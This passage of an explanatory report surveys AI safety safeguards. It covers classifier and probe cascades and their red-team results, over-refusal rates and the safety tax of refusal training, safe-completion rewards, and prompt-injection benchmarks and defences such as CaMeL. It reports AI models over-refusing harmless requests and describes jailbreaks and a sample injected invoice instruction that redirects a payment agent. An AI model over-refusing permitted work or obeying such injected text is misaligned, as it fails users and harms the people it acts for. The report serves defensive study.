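The second check, the classifier, can therefore offset a moderately high probe score more easily than a very high one. Suppose the system blocks exchanges with a combined score above zero. An exchange with a probe score of 2 can continue if the classifier's score is below about −2.4, but one with a probe score of 6 needs a classifier score below about −7.3.

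The team ran this system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the cost formula gives 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. This agrees with the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

In the comparison below, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

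| System | Computing, relative to previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
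| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The computing figures are percentages of what the previous generation of classifiers used, so the 100% in the first row doesn't mean that those classifiers doubled the computing needed to run Claude. If they added about 24%, as the 2025 system did, then the system listed at 3.5% would add about 0.8% to the main model's computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar estimate, roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to a smaller main model.

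Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure is the statistically insignificant rise in the 5,000-conversation sample, measured with different classifiers on a different model. In the four-system comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The last step raised them from 0.036% to 0.050%, although the two systems handled different models' traffic. That step may have saved computing while blocking slightly more requests. These rates count every flagged request, including any that were rightly flagged, so the final system wrongly blocked at most 0.05% of traffic.

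### How much the red-team counts establish

The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate rests on one discovery. If it were no more secure than the previous generation, the expected number in 198,000 attempts would be

198,000 × 13/695,000 = 3.7.

When events are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count. The chance of finding one or none would be

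e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

If the final system had the same vulnerability rate as the older one, testers would still have found one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time, or about 15% after allowing for uncertainty in the older system's true rate. The evidence that the final system is better than the cascade is even weaker, because at the cascade's rate testers would have found one or none about 48% of the time.

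There is better evidence for reading prompts and answers together, which all three newer systems do. Testers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts across the three, less than half the previous generation's rate. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. The systems were grouped after the results were known, so this calculation probably overstates the evidence a little.

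More testing could show whether the final system has a lower rate of serious vulnerabilities than the previous generation. If red-teamers doubled their attempts on the final system and found only one additional serious vulnerability, the probability of finding so few at the previous generation's rate would fall to about 2%.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Red-teamers learn from one attempt to the next, and one skilled person can find several related weaknesses. Such clustering makes small counts even less reliable. The time needed to find an attack hasn't risen steadily either. The one universal attack on the exchange classifier took a self-reported 100 hours, while serious attacks on the cascade took 33 hours on average and the one serious attack on the final system took 30.

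The reduction in computing is much better established. It follows from the design, appeared across a month of real traffic, and is far too large to be due to chance. Anthropic appears to have cut the computing its safeguards need by a factor of about 29 compared with the previous generation, with no sign that this weakened them, and may have made them stronger.

The tests also changed between systems. The previous generation guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference between the first two models mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and showed red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes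 should have made the attackers more effective. If they did, the systems improved more than the counts suggest. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged red-teamers from reporting attacks that answered six or seven, even though these would have counted as serious.

Anthropic recruited and paid the red-teamers, chose the questions and ran the grader. Outside organisations, including the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes, also attacked various versions, but the published counts come from Anthropic's own programme. No participant in that programme found an attack on the cascade that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a successful attack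 in a reward programme is therefore weak evidence about how the cascade would fare against the best-equipped attackers.

The results also cover only weapons capable of mass harm. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make nerve agents, so a classifier can block such requests while letting most ordinary traffic through. In the pharmacy, a classifier for overdose questions might need to refuse many more harmless requests, such as the one from the toddler's parent, to catch the same share of harmful ones.

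### Probes at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Reflection AI

Cybersecurity is a harder test for probes, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same help. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has deployed probes based on this work in its Gemini models. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a separate LLM classifier.

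The table compares a simple probe, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge.

| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
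| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the entire prompt, so a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the result. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Another version used the highest scores from individual tokens and missed no attacks in long prompts, but it wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much computing, so the selected probe saved computing both before and after deployment.

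Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds with a formula that gives the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of a false negative rate. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, these weights would still imply that missing an attack was about 1,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking an ordinary request.

A cascade in which the probe classified clear cases and Flash classified doubtful ones also worked well here, making fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The best result came from sending about 8% of prompts to Flash. Only the difference in cost is certain, because the error ranges for accuracy overlap widely.

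Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily control a model's internal activations. In the Gemini results, the selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, which supports this argument. But it missed twice as many attacks as Flash when another model had rewritten them, which contradicts the argument. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

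OpenAI's published work suggests another way to use more computation on a probe. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), its interpretability team asked the model whether a text had some property, then read the activations that the question produced. According to the team's summary, *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, this worked better than asking alone or probing alone. It also worked with little training data. But the model has to process an extra question each time, so the computation added by the probe is no longer negligible.

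OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a cascade for a different purpose, monitoring the company's internal use of its models for unauthorised behaviour. Activation probes form the first layer. A model then reviews cases, an AI agent investigates them, and further automated investigation follows before people respond.

Reflection AI, another model developer, has reported the most detailed measurements of how a probe affects a running service. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on more than a million passages from long sessions in which an AI agent used software tools. They labelled each passage separately so that the probe would flag a harmful request but stop flagging if the model refused.

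With both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3, a general LLM used as a judge, caught 72.7%. The probe's advantage was mostly in locating the harm within a session. It was only slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, catching 94.1% of harmful sessions compared with 92.6% for Kimi K3. The probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, many of them within harmful sessions, while Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%. On a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe interrupted 0.56%.

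Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had beaten the model's existing safeguards. The share of all attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt. Even so, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

The probe slowed the system more than expected from its operation count. The team served the main model on four GPUs to 64 users at once and held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, total output fell by 4.8% and the median time to first token rose from 288 to 385 ms. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the output loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware, so output per GPU was about 20% lower than without the probe.

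## Experiments on refusals and safer answers

The guardrails described so far leave the main model unchanged. Safety training changes the model itself, and its main drawback is lower answer quality. The model may start to refuse harmless requests or do worse at unrelated tasks such as mathematics.

### Why refusal training causes over-refusal

In refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns whatever features of a request best predict a refusal, and these may be superficial. If nearly every training request that contains the word "kill" is paired with a refusal, the model can learn to refuse any request that contains it. It would then refuse to help a programmer who wants to stop a running program and asks "how do I kill a Python process?"

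Paired tests detect over-refusal by including harmless and harmful prompts with similar wording. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" gets one prompt in each pair wrong. A model that refuses everything does perfectly on the harmful prompts and fails all the harmless ones. XSTest popularised the method in 2023, and OR-Bench followed in 2024.

Many models now refuse so few of XSTest's harmless prompts that the test can fail to detect excessive refusal. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested five open models, none of which refused more than 3.2% of these prompts. After further safety training, one of them, Qwen3-8B, still refused only 1.1%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak, rose from 0.5% to 11.3%. XSTest still exposes severe cases. Sun, Liu and colleagues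 (2026), in *SAVeR²*, found that the safety-trained model RealSafe-R1 refused 61% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

### Current over-refusal rates

Anthropic tests how often its models refuse harmless requests about sensitive topics. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives an over-refusal rate of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports 0.23% for Opus 4.5. *Section 8*, in an online summary of a later Anthropic system card, gives 0.71% for Opus 4.6 and 0.06% for Claude Mythos Preview.

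Mythos Preview's low over-refusal rate came with more harmful answers. It mishandled about 2.2% of harmful requests, compared with 0.7% for Opus 4.6, and nearly all of the difference came from requests about illegal drugs. Some newer models show similar trade-offs. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Opus 5 did well on both measures, and Anthropic describes its over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

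Refusal rates for biology prompts can be much higher than these averages. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 attempts at harmless tasks, while Mistral Large 3 refused 1 of 180 attempts at tasks of all kinds. The test had only 12 different harmless prompts, and some of the Claude refusals may have come from Anthropic's separate classifiers for biological weapons. One change in the prompts' framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

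### The "safety tax" on reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call the ability that such a model loses through safety training the safety tax:

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after).

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three models built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their main example was s1.1-32B. Learning to reason had raised its average score on mathematics and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but also its rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

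The team then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired each question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. This cut harmful answers to 0.8% but lowered the reasoning score to 32.5%, below its level before the model learned to reason. The other dataset, SafeChain, had longer reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. Training on it lowered the reasoning score by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

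This was a harsh test, since the safety data contained no mathematics or harmless questions to show the model when long reasoning was useful. The loss also depended on where the data came from. On one science test, training on SafeChain lowered the score of s1.1-32B by seven points but that of a DeepSeek model by only one. Huang and colleagues suggest that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model already writes.

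### Attempts to avoid the tax

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by having the model reword the safety examples before it was trained on them. With the reworded DirectRefusal data, a 7-billion-parameter model kept most of its reasoning ability but still lost nine points. They also found that ten examples could make it refuse effectively, which suggests that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

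If refusing takes so little new learning, a very small change to the model should be enough. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, froze the model's weight matrices, the large tables that hold its parameters, and trained only a small correction to each one they changed:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A.

W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this method trains 8,192 numbers when r = 1, while ordinary training can change about 16.8 million.

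In tests, that was enough to make models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters about as safe as fully trained models. Their reasoning scores stayed close to the original, even though they were trained on DirectRefusal, the dataset that had done so much damage in the earlier experiment. However, the method did not work well on models without reasoning training, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test it against jailbreaks.

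Fu and colleagues changed the examples instead. Their method, OPSA, trains the model on answers that it writes during training:

1. The model answers a harmful or harmless prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the model reads the same prompt and answer, along with an extra instruction. For harmful prompts the instruction encourages refusal, and for harmless ones it encourages help.
3. At each token, training moves the model's probabilities for the next token towards those of the copy.

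The model and the copy already agree on most tokens, so training mainly affects those where they differ. On harmful prompts, these are mostly among the first ten tokens, which usually determine whether the answer helps or refuses. The trained model doesn't need the extra instruction, so it has no additional text to process.

Sun and colleagues trained on safety and reasoning tasks together and removed conflicts between them. Each task produces a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how training will adjust each parameter. If the safety gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r point partly in opposite directions, the method replaces g_s with

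g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / (g_r · g_r)] × g_r.

For example, if g_s is (3, −1) and g_r is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). This keeps the safety change to the first parameter and removes the change to the second, which would have harmed reasoning. The guarantee is approximate because it holds only for very small training steps and for the reasoning tasks in the training data.

In the table, each study uses its own set of tests, so the before-and-after changes are more informative than comparisons between studies.

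| Safety training | Reasoning score | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, 32B model (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4 → 32.5 | 60.4% → 0.8% | – |
| DirectRefusal, 7B model (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8 → 18.5 | 61.7% → 0.5% | – |
| Reworded DirectRefusal, 7B model (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8 → 48.7 | 61.7% → 3.7% | – |
| OPSA, average of five models (Fu and colleagues) | 68.3 → 67.9 | 54.1% → 12.5% | 0.7% → 7.0% |
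| SAVeR², 7B model (Sun and colleagues) | 65.5 → 64.8 | 48.3% → 1.0% | 4.7% → 47.7% |

The large loss of reasoning ability in the 2025 experiment therefore came mostly from the training method. However, the SAVeR² model's score on one coding test still fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a drop that its average does not show. *EOPSA* (2026), which proposes a more selective version of training on the model's own answers, argues that existing versions still harm general reasoning. When Sun and colleagues applied their method to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, its score on a general knowledge test fell by 1.3 points.

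The models kept their reasoning ability but became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, as the last column shows. This is a bigger problem, because reasoning ability isn't much use when a model refuses to answer. Sun and colleagues reduced the 47.7% refusal rate to 22.3% by adding harmless but harmful-looking prompts to the training data, but harmful answers rose from 1% to 4%.

### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

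A model trained only to comply or refuse has to guess the user's intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's o3 model handled two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious. An attacker could therefore get the details by rewording the request, and an honest user who worded it clumsily would be refused.

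OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. The developer first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and training favours those with higher rewards. The reward for an answer is

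r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy gets a safety score of 0, and a minor one gets something in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer way to reach the same goal.

With some invented scores, an ambiguous request might produce these rewards:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
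|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from compensating for danger. An extremely dangerous but useful answer scores 0 under multiplication, but if the reward were h + s, it could score 1.0, almost as much as the flat refusal's 1.1.

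This could help the pharmacy with its hardest case, in which the distressed man and the toddler's parent ask nearly the same question. An assistant could tell both to call emergency services or a poison centre now, and could describe the symptoms that need urgent care, without stating a fatal dose or having to work out which of them was asking.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because the model gave explanations and alternatives instead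 of bare refusals.

Human reviewers who didn't know which model had written each answer also favoured the safe-completion version. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's in 30%, with the rest tied. OpenAI's products showed larger gains. GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 for safety on dual-use prompts. But it also differed from o3 in design, data and general ability, so the comparison between matched versions is better evidence of the training method's effect.

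OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra achieved a "Pareto improvement" over its predecessor, meaning that it handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also added fewer excessive or judgmental caveats. OpenAI ran these tests without outside safeguards, so the improvement comes from the model. The improvement could have several causes, since Astra is also more capable and had new training against jailbreaks. OpenAI also built the harmful-request tests around cases that existing models had handled badly, which tends to make a newer model look better.

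### Reasoning about the policy first

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model to consider the safety policy before it answers. The developer adds the policy to prompts, records the model's reasoning and answers, and discards unsafe examples. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning. The finished model can apply the policy from memory, so users don't have to wait for it to process several pages of rules.

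Reasoning can improve both safety and answer quality because the model considers what the user is asking for before it answers. It can work out that a Python process is a program, or that an innocently worded question asks for weapon instructions. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 open models, the three safest were all reasoning models. But Huang and colleagues found that learning to reason made s1.1-32B much less safe. Reasoning seems to help when models are trained to use it for safety. Otherwise, it can make them better at answering dangerous questions.

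More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce over-refusal. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% of harmless requests with standard thinking and 0.04% with extended thinking, but the margins of error overlap. Extended thinking raised the rate for Opus 4.5.

A model's reasoning can be unsafe even when its answer is safe. On a test that judges both, Sun and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave safe answers 99% of the time, but its reasoning met the test's safety standard only 49% of the time. A company that displays the reasoning therefore has to check it too.

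The added wait depends on how much the model writes. Huang and colleagues published s1.1-32B's reasoning about a one-line question on Spanish swearing, with 731 words cut to save space. The omitted words alone come to roughly 1,000 tokens, which would take about ten seconds to generate at the pharmacy assistant's speed of 100 tokens a second. A model that already reasons about every question would need only a few extra sentences about policy, which would add half a second if they came to 50 tokens.

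### Which refusals people prefer

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how people react to different forms of refusal. Each of 480 participants in the United States saw eight requests and replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The researchers gave each participant a harmless motive for half of the requests and a malicious one for the other half. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a humour book or looking for material to offend people. The reply was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal:

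- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal that offers related information
- "partial compliance", which gives general information without details that the user could act on.

Participants liked full answers best, even when they had a malicious motive. Among the refusals, they preferred partial compliance. Compared with a full answer, it lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the system again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave reasons or related information were rated between partial compliance and flat refusal. Whether the reply matched participants' expectations explained the most variation in ratings, and their motive explained almost none.

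Nine language models the team tested seldom used partial compliance. Their training may partly explain this, since reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial compliance last.

The participants were playing a role and rated each reply immediately, so the study can't show how a customer with a real problem would behave. Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, also means a deliberately vague answer with no notice that something has been left out, so the antibiotic customer might take it as complete advice. A safe completion can include the same general information and a statement of what was omitted, which seems better for a pharmacy even if some customers find it less pleasant. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious approach, in which the model refuses the same requests as before but adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

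### Whether the preferred answers help attackers

A partial answer gives an attacker more usable information than a flat refusal. Zheng and colleagues could not measure how much more, because they screened every reply to make sure it contained nothing harmful.

In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit activity slightly more often than the refusal-trained one, but its unsafe answers were usually less dangerous. The same pattern appeared in the products. Among unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A small increase in failures could therefore still mean less harm overall.

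But these tests graded each answer separately. An attacker could ask for an overview, ask about each part in a new conversation, and combine the individually safe answers into something harmful. Average success rates can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. When Fu and colleagues attacked their OPSA version of Qwen3-8B with a collection of human-written jailbreaks, only 0.7% of attempts succeeded, but for 61.6% of the harmful tasks, at least one jailbreak worked.

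OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra against attackers that adapted over several messages, and it resisted them better than earlier models did. Helpful refusals evidently don't have to make a model easier to exploit, although Astra's separate training against jailbreaks may explain the improvement. To isolate the effect of the refusals, a developer could give red-teamers the same goals and number of attempts against a refusal-trained model and a safe-completion model, then grade everything they collected from each model as a whole.

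## Benchmarks of agents under prompt injection

An agent is an LLM system that carries out a task by using software tools over several steps. Suppose the pharmacy's manager has one that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. A supplier sends a genuine invoice for $480, but a criminal with access to the supplier's mailbox has added an instruction to send $5,000 to another account. If the agent follows this instruction, the pharmacy loses $5,000, whereas a chatbot that followed it would only give the manager an odd reply.

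The attack can work because the model receives the manager's request and the supplier's email as one stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that nobody knew a reliable way to make a model obey one part of that stream and treat the rest only as information. An agent also keeps what it has read in its context, so one bad email can affect later steps. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, argue that this persistence, combined with tool use, can let a small compromise cause a whole task to fail.

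Small delays add up over many steps, as false flags do. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), two security checks together took 15 ms per message. Six agents exchanged 15 messages, so the checks added 225 ms, or 4.7%, to a 4.8-second workflow. The pharmacy's 0.2-second input check would add three seconds to the same workflow if it ran on every message.

### How benchmarks score an agent

Benchmarks for agents usually report the attack success rate and two completion rates. *RAISED* (2026) defines clean utility as the share of tasks the agent completes when it is not under attack, and utility under attack as the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task.

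An agent asked to pay a supplier can complete that task and still follow malicious instructions in an email to pay a criminal as well. An agent that never opens emails would avoid this attack, but it would also fail to pay the supplier.

AgentDojo, released in 2024, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes its four simulated settings: banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The benchmark uses the final state of the simulation and the record of tool calls to determine whether the attack succeeded. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases.

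AgentDojo's original attacks are too weak to test current models well. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, even without a defence. Its tasks are also predictable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it has started, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan.

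The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and all of them require replanning. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a web page asking the customer to log in before paying. A defence that ignores every outside instruction will therefore fail. The table shows some of the results.

| Defence | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
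|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | GPT-4o | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI (detection) | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PromptGuard2 (detection) | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| CaMeL (design) | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT (design) | GPT-4o | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| None | Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
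| Meta SecAlign (training) | Modified Llama 3.3 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Li and colleagues emphasised older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on the attack wording used in the study. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which removes a protection that many products have. Each task accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the completion rate, so small differences in that rate mean little.

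### Detecting injected instructions

A detector scans each email or web page before the agent reads it and flags text that looks like an injection. On AgentDyn, the ProtectAI detector blocked nearly all attacks but also prevented nearly all useful work, because it could not distinguish a request to log in from an attack. PromptGuard2 did not measurably harm the agent's work when there was no attack, but it discards a tool's entire output if it finds an injection, so in the pharmacy example the agent would lose the $480 invoice along with the criminal's line.

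If an invoice contained a suspicious passage, removing only that passage would keep the rest of the invoice available to the agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a "sanitizer" that cleans what tools return. With the sanitizer, the agent used about half as many input tokens on the median task as it did without a defense, but 2.67 times as many output tokens.

Detection becomes harder to justify as models improve. In *AutoDojo*, the PIGuard detector reduced the success of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but clean utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. If one task in 100 met such an attack, the pharmacy would lose at least about 350 tasks for each attack the detector prevented. This might be worthwhile if each attack could empty a bank account, but a limit on payments would probably protect the account with fewer lost tasks.

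### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, giving the most authority to the company running the agent, less to the user, and none to an email or web page. Like refusal training, this does not necessarily slow the agent down.

Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection, had the best balance of security and task completion on AgentDyn. However, when there was no attack, it completed 55% of tasks, compared with 10% for the original Llama. Resistance to attacks can't explain that difference, so the models probably also differed in some other way that affected their use of tools. *INFUSE* (2026) provides further evidence that training against injection improves security, since Meta SecAlign was the only one of the three defences in its additional tests to do so measurably.

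OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6 Astra, resistance to instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. When users tried to override instructions from OpenAI or a product's developer, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time.

The security company Gray Swan also tested Astra on 1,810 attacks involving coding, tools and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts matter because a criminal can send the pharmacy 15 emails at almost no cost. These scores cover only attacks, so they don't measure how much legitimate work Astra completed.

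*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that adaptive attackers defeat detection and training methods that pass static tests.

### Limiting what outside text can influence

A design-based defence assumes that injected text may fool the model and restricts what the agent can then do. *NetInjectBench* (2026) compares this approach with others for agents that manage computer networks. Undefended agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacked cases. Safety instructions in the prompt reduced this to 25.6%, and a second model acting as a judge reduced it to 10%. A fixed policy that required proof of authorisation allowed no unsafe actions, provided that attackers could not tamper with the authorisation records.

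CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies this idea to a whole task. Willison explains it with an agent that sends email, and the same steps work for the pharmacy's payments:

1. A planning model reads only the manager's request, "Pay the invoice in our supplier's latest email." It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the amount and account number, and sends the payment.
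2. Other software, the interpreter, runs the program line by line. To extract the amount and account number, it gives the email to a second model, which has no tools and can only return values in a fixed format.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. The account number came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted, along with anything computed from it.
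4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy might always allow the agent to read email but allow payments only to accounts already on the pharmacy's books. For any other account, the interpreter can ask the manager.

The criminal's line can't add a payment, because the planning model wrote the program without access to the email. It might still cause the second model to return the criminal's account number instead of the supplier's. Willison's 2023 design had this weakness, and CaMeL addresses it with the labels and policy check. But a policy that covers only account numbers would still let the pharmacy overpay its real supplier, so the policy should also limit amounts.

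The design can also improve privacy. The planning model never receives the email, and the second model's task is easier, so a small model on the pharmacy's own computers might be able to do it.

These benefits come with substantially lower task completion, much higher token use and possible delays. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), GPT-5.1 completed 98.4% of tasks without a defence and 77.0% with CaMeL, although this comparison comes from the developers of a rival defence, Argus. In the tests in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, estimate that a task in which the second model must read ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

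CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks because it can't rewrite its plan. If the supplier's email said that the invoice was now on a website, the pharmacy's agent would need to visit the site and log in, but CaMeL's plan would contain no such steps. Every AgentDyn task requires this kind of change to the plan, so CaMeL may still be useful for routine payments.

CaMeL's guarantees also have gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes cases where the interpreter leaves a value labelled as trusted even though it depends on untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that each policy check considers one tool call at a time and can't easily express rules about a whole task, such as a limit on the total the agent may pay in a day.

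### Reducing the cost of protective designs

Tallam and Miller, who work at a security startup, suggest reducing CaMeL's extra computation by reusing plans for common requests and reading structured data with ordinary software instead of a model. They report that these changes cut token use and delay by up to 50% in internal tests. In the pharmacy, many invoices follow a standard format, so a simple program could extract the amount.

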